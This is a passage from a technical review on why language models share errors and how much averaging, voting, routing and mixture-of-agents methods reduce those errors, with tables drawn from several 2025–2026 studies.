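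When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors more random, since a model may reason longer on a run because it is unsure. Another forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, likewise argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion about length. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, is a more direct test, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

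The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, they also had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

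Part of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions follows from how it is defined. If a small model misses a two-option question in 90% of runs, its error-incoherence on that question is 10%. A larger model that misses it in half of its runs makes fewer errors, but they are less predictable, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

On easy questions, larger models may have stopped making most of their occasional slips, which would leave a few questions they always miss. Some of those questions could have faulty answer keys. Hägele and colleagues assume every key is right, so when a model gives the true answer on every run but the key is wrong, they count the whole error as bias.

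### What remains after averaging one model

To test averaging directly, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They formed ensembles of up to 32 runs and averaged the probabilities within each. For each ensemble size, they compared ten ensembles with no runs in common. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, as theory predicts, and bias did not change.

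The error that remains after averaging is therefore more consistent than a single run's error. The table shows this for a model whose error is half bias and half variance.

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share that repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 80% |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.516 | 97% |

Averaging reduces the total error by almost half, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first few runs. A second ensemble of 32 runs from the same model would make almost exactly the same errors as the first.

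Unlike averaging, a majority vote can increase the repeating error. For example, a model might answer one two-option question correctly in 60% of runs and another in 40%. Averaging the probabilities over many runs lowers the error on both, from 0.8 to 0.32 on the first and from 1.2 to 0.72 on the second. A majority vote over many runs makes the first answer always right and the second always wrong, so the errors become 0 and 2. Averaging the probabilities and then picking the most likely option has the same effect.

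Hägele and colleagues measured repeated runs of a fixed model but did not compare the biases of different models, so their results can't show whether Sonnet 4 shares the errors that o4-mini repeats on GPQA. They also point out a practical limit to repeated runs, which is that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### Errors within and between models

Fermi problems make it possible to measure both kinds of repetition, because high and low estimates can cancel when averaged. Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* uses 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most models answered each problem about 350 times. The paper measures error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has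 an error of −1.

Fortuna and Bertalanič write the error of each answer as

e = μ + c + u

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is how far its average error on this question differs from μ, and u is what changes from run to run. Averaging runs of one model reduces only u.

Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Under the formula for effective votes, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65. The 1.65 figure is a projection, since the pool had only 15 models.

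One run's random deviation nevertheless didn't predict another's. For a given question and set of runs, the correlation between these deviations was between −0.01 and 0.03. The runs shared an error because they all relied on the same model's mistaken estimate of the quantity. Averaging thirty runs reduced a typical model's error by 1.7%, and no model's by more than 5.4%. It would have reduced errors of the same size by 74 to 79% if they had been equally likely to be too high or too low on each question.

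If the models' errors are equally variable, the two correlations imply that about 59% of the variance in a single answer's error is common to the models, 32% is specific to one model, and 9% comes from differences between runs. The next table shows how much of this variance would remain after averaging, excluding the overall error μ.

| Answers averaged | Error variance remaining |
|---|---|
| One answer | 100% |
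| 30 answers from one model | 91% |
| One answer from each of 15 models | 62% |
| 30 answers from each of 15 models | 61% |

Adding models therefore helps much more than adding runs, but most of the error remains either way. The gains in the experiment were smaller, partly because Fortuna and Bertalanič judged teams by absolute rather than squared error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with using the same number of runs from each model alone. No mixture was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model.

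The overall error μ was even harder to reduce. Each of the 15 models overestimated on average, although for five of them the result was compatible with no bias. If the models' biases had been independent, some would have been positive and others negative, and averaging the 15 models would have reduced the typical bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. The actual factor was 1.00, or no reduction, because biases with the same sign don't cancel. Adding another model that also overestimates wouldn't help.

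This result concerns the overall bias. Errors on individual questions did partly cancel between models. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, so no weighting of these models could remove the bias in either range. On a second set of questions, from the Science Olympiad, the factor was 1.65, so some biases did cancel. But that set's answer key records only powers of ten, which shifts every model's measured error upward.

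Wrong answer keys would create the same kind of shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions (5.5%) because the models largely agreed with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They could independently check the true value for four of the flagged questions, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 changed the average error shared across models by only 5.3%, so these questions explain little of the overlap. The audit can't find a wrong key when the models disagree with each other.

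The models were small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off their extended reasoning, so the correlations may not apply to current frontier models. They also used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When they raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the estimates more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-run team's average changed by about 1% at most.

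Averaging can help more when a model's errors vary from run to run. On a set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation between runs of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was only about 0.19. Averaging thirty runs reduced its error by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the median model on the same questions.

### Giving each run a different strategy

Another way to reduce the repeating error is to make the runs approach a problem differently. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The main model, gpt-oss-120b (a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b), made eight attempts at each problem, and the final answer came from a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts.

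Normally all eight attempts used the same general instructions. For the experiment, Nitarach gave some attempts instructions to begin with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem first.

| Model and instructions | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard instructions for all eight | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| gpt-oss-120b, five standard and three different | 40 |
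| gpt-oss-120b, three standard and five different | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two attempts with each of four strategies | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20b, standard instructions for all eight | 31.0 (mean of 3 runs) |

Mixing strategies made little difference compared with the 8-point gap between the two models. The evidence doesn't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made performance worse, because each mixture had only one run, and runs with identical standard instructions scored anywhere from 34 to 42. A strategy of writing code first scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34 on repeat runs. The experiment can rule out a large benefit from mixing for this model, but not a small one. It also did not test whether mixed strategies could raise the smaller model to the larger one's level.

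Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling already makes the attempts nearly independent, which leaves no correlation for different prompts to remove. The supporting calculation can't show this. For each problem, Nitarach estimated both the model's accuracy and the correlation between attempts from the same count of correct answers. If v of N attempts are correct, the estimated accuracy is v/N, and the formula for the correlation is

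[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for any value of v. It is −0.14 with eight attempts and −0.5 with three, which are the values Nitarach reports. A useful estimate would have to compare results across problems, as Fortuna and Bertalanič did across questions.

The competition's organizers also found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. The model could therefore solve nearly every problem, yet the vote was wrong on almost 11 of the 50 in an average run. In some of these failures, the correct answer probably appeared among the eight attempts but lost the vote. Nitarach attributes the whole gap between the best voting score, 42, and 45.5 to such losses, but part of it must arise because the voting score comes from eight attempts and the 45.5 from 20.

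### When the remaining errors repeat

Rerunning a model can reveal an error only if the answer changes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's default answer and 15 sampled answers are all wrong and all have the same meaning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites that study's finding that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models and sometimes became more common. Althoubi also cites its finding that a detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, when guessing would score 0.5.

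Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The experiment used two model sizes and five benchmarks, with eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors came from a different and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model missed at least twice in both modes. In all nine comparisons that had enough data, the wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

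This is compatible with the link that Hägele and colleagues found between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. Althoubi compared wrong answers only with each other, whereas error-incoherence also counts changes between right and wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in six of eight runs and the same wrong answer in the other two. Its wrong answers match, but three quarters of its error is variance.

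Voting was no less useful overall, even though the errors were more repetitive. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, so a vote was likely to fail on far fewer problems. On a set of mathematics problems, a vote of eight answers produced about a quarter fewer errors than a single answer, whether or not the model reasoned.

Discussion between runs can also produce agreement without removing the repeating error. Fortuna and Bertalanič showed each run the other estimates from its team and let it revise its own twice. In teams of five, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but the repeating error on each question hardly changed. Because of a software fault, some runs saw misread versions of the others' estimates, but excluding those teams gave the same result. In a separate test, runs that revised without seeing any other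 estimates improved at least as much, even though their estimates moved further apart.

Users get less warning of errors from a team that has converged in this way than from a single model whose answers change from run to run. However, the team's errors are easier to reproduce, so a test with known answers can reveal them in one attempt. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to fit a simple correction to the models' estimates. On new questions, the correction removed the overall bias and reduced a typical model's error by 2.7%, but left the errors specific to each question almost unchanged.

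## Evidence on why models come to err alike

Averaging removes the errors that change from run to run, so the errors that remain must come from something the runs share. When different models share errors, the source could be the text they learned from, answers copied from another model, similar tuning, or a faulty input that they all receive. Kim and colleagues linked agreement to company, architecture and size, but a regression on finished models can't show which of these matters, because two models from one company usually have many things in common. Researchers have run controlled experiments mainly on copied answers and faulty inputs. Nearly all the evidence on shared text, tuning and architecture comes from comparing models that companies had already built.

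### Shared text and copied answers

Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so many models could learn the same widespread falsehood. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical language models on texts that overlap to different degrees, then count the shared errors. Neither Kim's survey nor Goel's did that. Bommasani and colleagues did vary shared training data, but in algorithms that make decisions about people. Shared text is still a plausible cause of shared errors in language models, but the size of its effect is unknown.

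Copying between models is easier to study. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, often to get a small model that behaves like a large one. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, separates the student's distance from the teacher (imitation error) from its distance from the truth (true error). If the teacher misses part of the pattern, the student learns to miss it too, so its imitation error keeps falling while its true error stalls.

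Suppose a house's price depends on floor area and flood risk, and the teacher model ignores flood risk. A student model trained on the teacher's valuations will match them more closely as training continues, and will overvalue the same flood-prone houses. So will any other student of that teacher, even if a different company builds it with a different design.

A teacher's random errors can instead make its students disagree more. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) treats a simple case, linear regression, in which each of the teacher's answers is its usual prediction plus random noise. The expected disagreement between separately trained students grows in proportion to the variance of that noise, and each student becomes less accurate. The disagreement grows this way only if each student learns from its own sample of the teacher's answers. If several developers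 train on the same published file of answers, all their models share its random errors.

Goel and colleagues measured how often errors pass from one language model to another through training labels. They had small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, label two-option questions. They then trained larger models, with 7 to 9 billion, on those labels and, for comparison, trained the same larger models on correct labels. On new questions that the small model got wrong and the correctly trained large model got right, the large model trained on the small model's labels answered 71.9% correctly and repeated the small model's mistake on the other 28.1%.

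Some of those mistakes would have occurred without copying, because training on a different half of the correctly labeled data was enough to change about 11% of a model's answers. On the training questions, the large model repeated about 44% of the small model's mistakes. The training method also rewarded the large model for keeping its own confident answers, so plain imitation would probably have passed on more mistakes.

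*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested image classifiers and included a control group of students whose "teacher" gave random outputs. In one set of ten runs, students with a real teacher disagreed with that teacher's predictions about six percentage points less often than the control students did. Distillation therefore made students resemble the teacher, but the control students were the most accurate, so the resemblance was not what improved accuracy. Distillation passed on more of the teacher's behavior when the teacher had fitted its training images less closely. This is consistent with the idea that a teacher with more errors passes on more of its behavior, but the researchers changed the fit by altering the training images, which could have had other effects.

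These experiments show that copying is a cause of shared error. They can't show how much of the overlap on public leaderboards comes from copying, because few developers say whose outputs they trained on. Leaving out pairs of models from the same developer, as Goel and colleagues did, removes only part of the effect, because a company can also distill from a rival's model.

### Instruction tuning and architecture

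Instruction tuning turns a newly trained language model, known as a base model, into an assistant by training it further on example instructions and good responses. In an appendix, Goel and colleagues split their 130 leaderboard models into base and instruction-tuned groups and compared models only within each group. CAPA rose with accuracy in both groups, and more steeply among the instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction datasets.

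This comparison is observational, and the two groups contain different models. If tuning makes models more confident, that alone could raise their CAPA. A direct test would tune some base models on the same instructions and others on different ones, then compare the wrong answers they choose.

In the same appendix, Goel and colleagues report a small comparison of architectures. Most language models are transformers, which relate each piece of text directly to all the earlier pieces. Mamba models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size. They compared a Mamba model from the Falcon3 family with a Falcon3 transformer, and each of these with transformers from Meta (Llama) and Mistral. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

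| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to increase diversity, and that training data and tuning may matter more. Their results seem to support Mamba as a source of diversity more than this conclusion suggests. In all four comparisons with a model from outside the Falcon family, Falcon Mamba's similarity score was less than half the Falcon transformer's. Among the tuned models, the Falcon transformer was also more similar to Llama and Mistral, which share its architecture, than to Falcon Mamba, which shares its family. Among the base models,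 it was more similar to Falcon Mamba. Every pair of models was more similar when tuned than in base form.

These results are tentative because there is only one Mamba model of each kind. The Falcon models may also differ in more than architecture. The comparison neither establishes nor rules out a real gain from mixing architectures.

### Whether models converge internally

Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns the input into a long list of numbers called a representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge toward a common statistical model of reality, even when the networks learned from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, strong models might share mistakes because they represent the world in the same way.

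The lists of two models can differ in length, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore give both models the same items and compare how the items relate to each other. A popular method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), records how similar every two items are within each model and measures how well the two sets of similarities match. Another method, mutual nearest neighbors, finds the k items closest to each item in each model. The score is the average of

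(number of neighbors common to both models) / k

If two models agree on 4 of the 10 nearest neighbors of each picture, they score 0.4.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being more alike. One is that CKA gives even unrelated models a score above zero. For a fixed number of items, that score rises with the length of the lists of numbers that represent each item, and larger models have longer lists. Nearest-neighbor comparisons are barely affected. With k neighbors and n items, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) regardless of list length, which is 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,001 items.

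The other problem is that deeper models have more chances to match by luck. A network produces a new representation at each layer, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, so that a picture no longer lined up with its own caption, and repeated the whole search for the best match. Many shuffles give a threshold that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

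(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.45 shrinks to 0.08.

After this correction, the convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbors, but no longer on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are close to each other.

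You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbor measures cover only nearby items and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA covers all items and depends on numerical similarities. They added a measure that covers all items but ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the set of links that connects every item with the smallest total length, then counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with model capability after the correction. The convergence therefore extends beyond small neighborhoods, but models converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

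The evidence against converging distances depends on how strictly the distances are compared. You et al. gave a shared link less credit the more its two lengths differed. If the lengths differ by 1%, the link keeps 99% of its credit at their most tolerant setting, 37% at the middle one and almost none at the strictest. The trend flattens at the strictest setting, which isn't surprising when a 1% difference counts as almost total disagreement.

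Both studies observed existing models, mostly pairing vision models with language models, and neither counted shared mistakes. Even two models whose representations match perfectly can make different mistakes, because each still has to turn its representation into an answer. Suppose two models arrange 100 pictures along a line in the same order with the same spacing. The first 50 show wolves and the rest show dogs. If one model draws the boundary after picture 45 and the other after picture 55, the first mislabels five wolves and the second mislabels five dogs, so they share no mistakes.

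Two models with different representations will also give the same wrong answer if both have learned the same false date. And a representation that came closer to reality might lead to fewer errors. Internal convergence could explain shared mistakes, but no one has yet shown that it causes them.

### Similar advice and style

Many everyday requests, such as one for a poem or for career advice, have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues report that language models respond to such requests in very similar ways, and warn of a long-term threat to human creativity. They tested models from families including Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In their best-known example, the models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters.

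Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined that example. They plotted the responses, applied clustering methods and had a language model label what each response compared time to. None of these checks supported the claim that the responses form two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compares responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two people who each write a metaphor about time will produce more similar sentences than two people writing about different subjects, even if both are imaginative. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to this effect, but some remained in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity,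 which counts against the original paper's conclusion that the remedy has to come from training.

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. When asked for a book that will change your life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. They said computer science in 90% of answers about what to study. When asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious choice, they switched to the same second choice. Giving the models specific details about the person changed their answers, as did giving them a random number to choose with.

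The models received only the questions, with no memory of the user and no system prompts like those companies add to their products. This may explain some of the similarity in their answers, since a model can't tailor its answers without information about the user.

None of these answers is an error in the sense that matters for a vote. An index fund may be good advice for most people, and if 65 advisers recommend it for good reasons, their agreement is not a problem. To find a shared error, one would need a case where the usual advice is wrong, such as someone who says they owe $10,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. If most models still recommended an index fund, they would share an error. Two models can also share an error while writing in very different styles, for example by giving the same wrong dosage.

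Tieman and Markou found a modest link between similar chat replies and shared wrong answers, so style and error are somewhat related. But counting similar phrases or recommendations is a poor substitute for counting shared mistakes.

### A faulty input that every model receives

Models whose training has nothing in common can still fail together if they all receive the same bad input, such as a flawed document. Researchers can test this directly because they control each model's input. Zinner's August 2026 study, which also adjusted leaderboard errors for difficulty, gave a panel of models severely conflicting instructions. Joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent (interval 3.4 to 5.9).

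Models can fail together more often without their errors becoming more correlated. If two models with independent errors each fail on 10% of questions, they both fail on 1%. If a confusing instruction raises each rate to 21%, they both fail on 4.4%, although their errors are still independent. Zinner presents the result as a demonstration that conflicting instructions can make models fail together, and does not claim to know how often this happens in practice.

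Milder faults had much less effect. Zinner also gave models wrong evidence or misleading instructions from which they could still recover, and compared giving all models the same fault with assigning faults separately. In an older panel of nine endpoints, shared wrong evidence modestly increased shared failure, though the data were limited. For a newer panel of six, the intervals were consistent with no change, but that test had only 100 items and could easily have missed an effect. Zinner had also predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would help more than replacing one of the endpoints. In both tests of this prediction, replacing an endpoint helped more.

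*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), a September follow-up, more cleanly isolates the effect of giving models the same corrupted record. Eight routes, each a particular model served by a particular provider, had to find and repair an error in a record. The tasks covered arithmetic, constraints, data extraction and tool use. For each item, Zinner prepared a pool of possible corruptions. In one condition, all eight routes received the same corruption from the pool, and in the other, each route received its own random draw. The table gives the results for the 1,677 items with complete data.

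| Failure to make the exact repair | Separate random draws | Same corruption for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of routes failing | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Items on which at least four routes failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Items on which all eight failed | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average barely moved, and its interval is consistent with no change, but the number of items on which every route failed rose from 77 to 117. Such an increase would be expected if some corruptions are harder to repair than others. For example, if half the corruptions make a route fail 70% of the time and the other half 50%, the average failure rate is 60% whether the routes receive separately drawn corruptions or the same one. All eight routes fail together 1.7% of the time when the corruptions are drawn separately, but 3.1% of the time when the routes share a draw, because all eight then sometimes face a hard corruption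 at once. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about uneven difficulty, except that the difficulty now lies in the input the experimenter chose.

Shared corruption explains only part of the joint failure. Even when the corruption was drawn separately for each route, all eight routes failed on 4.59% of items, compared with at most 1.5% if they had failed independently at their average rate. They were still working on the same underlying items, some of which were probably harder than others.

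Zinner's main measure is the ratio of how much the number of failing routes varies across items to how much it would vary if the routes failed independently. The shared corruption multiplied this ratio by 1.129 (interval 1.060 to 1.203), which reduced the effective number of votes by about 11%.

The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the result. The analysis weighted every item equally, although the plan called for giving each group of items a fixed, equal weight. Zinner also skipped a check, due before data collection, on whether there would be enough usable data, and the study fails that check when it is applied afterward. The comparison of all-eight failures was made after the planned analysis and was not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so it is promising but needs to be replicated.

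A route could also fail the repair test and still give the right final answer, because the test required a correction in an exact format. For wrong final answers, the same ratio rose by a factor of only 1.061, with an interval from 0.992 to 1.135, so the shared corruption may have had no effect on them.

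## Experiments with votes, routers and mixtures of agents

Models that share errors can still be worth combining. The gain depends on both the models and the procedure that turns their answers into one. Before a plurality vote, a program has to put the answers into a common form (so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same), and designers have to decide how to treat ties and answers the program can't read. A router sends each question to the model it predicts will do best, usually because that model did well on similar questions. In a mixture of agents, another model writes a new answer based on several drafts.

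### Votes against the best member

A vote usually beats the group's average member, but anyone who knows which member is best could simply use that one. With three models, the comparison depends on two kinds of question. A rescue is a question that the best model misses and both partners get right. A harm is a question that the best model gets right and both partners miss. If a right answer needs two votes to win, the vote and the best model do equally well on every other question, so

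vote's accuracy − best model's accuracy = rescue rate − harm rate

Suppose the best model has accuracy a, each partner has accuracy b, and errors are independent. Rescues then occur at a rate of (1 − a)b² and harms at a rate of a(1 − b)², and the vote beats the best model only if

a/(1 − a) < (b/(1 − b))²

Two partners with 70% accuracy each can help a model whose accuracy is at most 84%. A model with 90% accuracy needs partners that are each right more than 75% of the time. If some questions are hard for all three models, the partners will outvote the model less often both when it is wrong and when it is right, so only a test can show which effect is larger.

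*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) ran this test on groups of three models with three benchmarks. In every group, at least one partner correctly answered some question the best model missed, but the vote beat the best model in only a small minority of groups. Harms were on average 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as rescues, depending on the benchmark. The result was the same when the best model was chosen using a separate set of questions, so it doesn't come from picking the winner in hindsight.

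On the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 15, scored 90.5% alone. Models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, and all 15 votes counted equally, even though eight of the models answered less than 73% of the questions correctly.

In the counts that Manrique and colleagues published, at most three models were right on 27 of the 305 questions. The right answer couldn't win the vote on those questions, because at least 12 votes were split among three wrong options, so one of those options got at least four. The vote missed about 48 questions in total, so about 21 of its errors came on questions that four or more models answered correctly. If the wrong votes had been more scattered, the vote could have got some of those 21 right. Of the five questions that every model missed, one referred to a document the researchers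 hadn't supplied, one was ambiguous, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Models in the same group tended to have similar accuracy more than they tended to come from the same company, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because accurate models often agree just by being right.

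A rule that learns which model to trust can do better than counting every vote equally. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested a selector trained to choose among the answers of three models run locally. The selector scored 79.7%, six points above the vote (73.7%) but less than one point above the best model (78.8%). A perfect selector would have scored 90.3%, the oracle accuracy.

In a second group of seven models, the best model scored 95.3%. The selector beat the vote by 7.6 points, or 67.7% of the gap between the vote and the oracle accuracy. That gap was therefore about 11 points. Since oracle accuracy can't exceed 100%, the vote scored at most about 89%, and the selector could have beaten the best model by only about a point.

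### Choosing a model before it answers

A router picks one model to answer each question, so a wrong majority can't outvote a right answer. But it is hard to predict which model will be right. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and more than 400,000 instances from 21 datasets. The models had complementary strengths, but many of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. Adding models to the pool brought diminishing returns compared with choosing them carefully.

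*The Routing Plateau* (2026) examined which questions account for the gap between routers and oracle accuracy. On five benchmarks, the best router was 11 to 30 points below the oracle. On questions that at least half of the models answered correctly, the gap was only 3 to 6 points, and the top five routers were within 1.5 points of each other. Some narrowing was inevitable, since even a randomly chosen model is right at least half the time on those questions.

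Part of the remaining gap is probably impossible to close. If ten models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one of them is right 94% of the time. Oracle accuracy counts the question as correct whenever that happens, but no router could predict which model will guess right. Even an all-wrong rate near zero, like the one Chen found after correcting the grading, is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a real system could gain.

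### Merging drafts

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the mixture of agents, which arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each answer the user's request independently. A program combines their drafts with the original request in a new prompt, and each model in the next layer uses that prompt to write a better answer. In the last layer, a single model called the aggregator writes the final answer. The prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be biased or incorrect and an instruction to refine the drafts rather than copy them.

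The main version used six open models in three layers. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of real use. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted so that longer answers have no advantage. The mixture scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, the best single model in the comparison, scored 57.5%, and WizardLM, the strongest model in the mixture, scored 51.3%.

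Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to have different models write the drafts. In a two-layer version, six drafts from six models scored 61.3%, while six drafts from one model scored 56.7%. That single model appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, since it also scored 56.7% in a separate test of each model as a proposer. But WizardLM scored 63.8% in that separate test, higher than the six-model mixture.

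*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility systematically. Its method, Self-MoA, takes several drafts from one strong model and merges them with the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, merging six drafts from WizardLM scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for merging drafts from six different models. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merged the drafts in both cases, so this version of Self-MoA still involved two models. When one model both wrote and merged the drafts, the gains over a single answer were smaller. For two of the highest-ranked models on the leaderboard, scores rose from 76.7% to 78.5% for one and from 72.4% to 75.0% for the other.

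### The trade-off between quality and diversity

Li and colleagues then combined three small models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B was best at general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite at predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B at competition mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts, and Qwen2-7B merged the drafts in each mixture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and shows the best mixture for each benchmark.

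| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Self-MoA with the best model for the task, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Self-MoA with the best model for the task, merged by that model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On MMLU, Self-MoA's lead over the best mixture is only about three questions in 3,000. On the other two benchmarks, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. Merging can also lower accuracy when all the drafts come from the best model. On MATH, the answers Qwen2-7B produced by merging the specialist's drafts were less accurate than a single answer from the specialist.

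Self-MoA benefited from using the best model for each task, which a real system may not know. When Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's drafts for all three tasks, the average score was 59.7%. Two mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%, and the other 11 did worse. Li and colleagues report an average advantage of 3.8 points for Self-MoA, but this comes from choosing both the draft writer and the merging model separately for each task. With Qwen2-7B merging throughout, the advantage over the best mixture was 2.7 points.

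To measure the trade-off, Li and colleagues compared about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each benchmark. They defined quality as the average accuracy of the six proposers. For diversity they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different responses a set contains, so six identical drafts score 1 and six completely unrelated ones score 6. They then fitted the equation

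performance = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

with quality and diversity measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table divides α by β to show how much extra diversity would make up for a loss of one standard deviation in quality.

| Benchmark | Gain from quality (α) | Gain from diversity (β) | Extra diversity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.4 standard deviations |
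| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 3.2 standard deviations |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 standard deviations |

Diversity helps when quality stays the same, but adding a different model often lowers average quality enough to outweigh the benefit of diversity. The exact ratios depend on which combinations Li and colleagues tested, so they may not apply to other pools of models.

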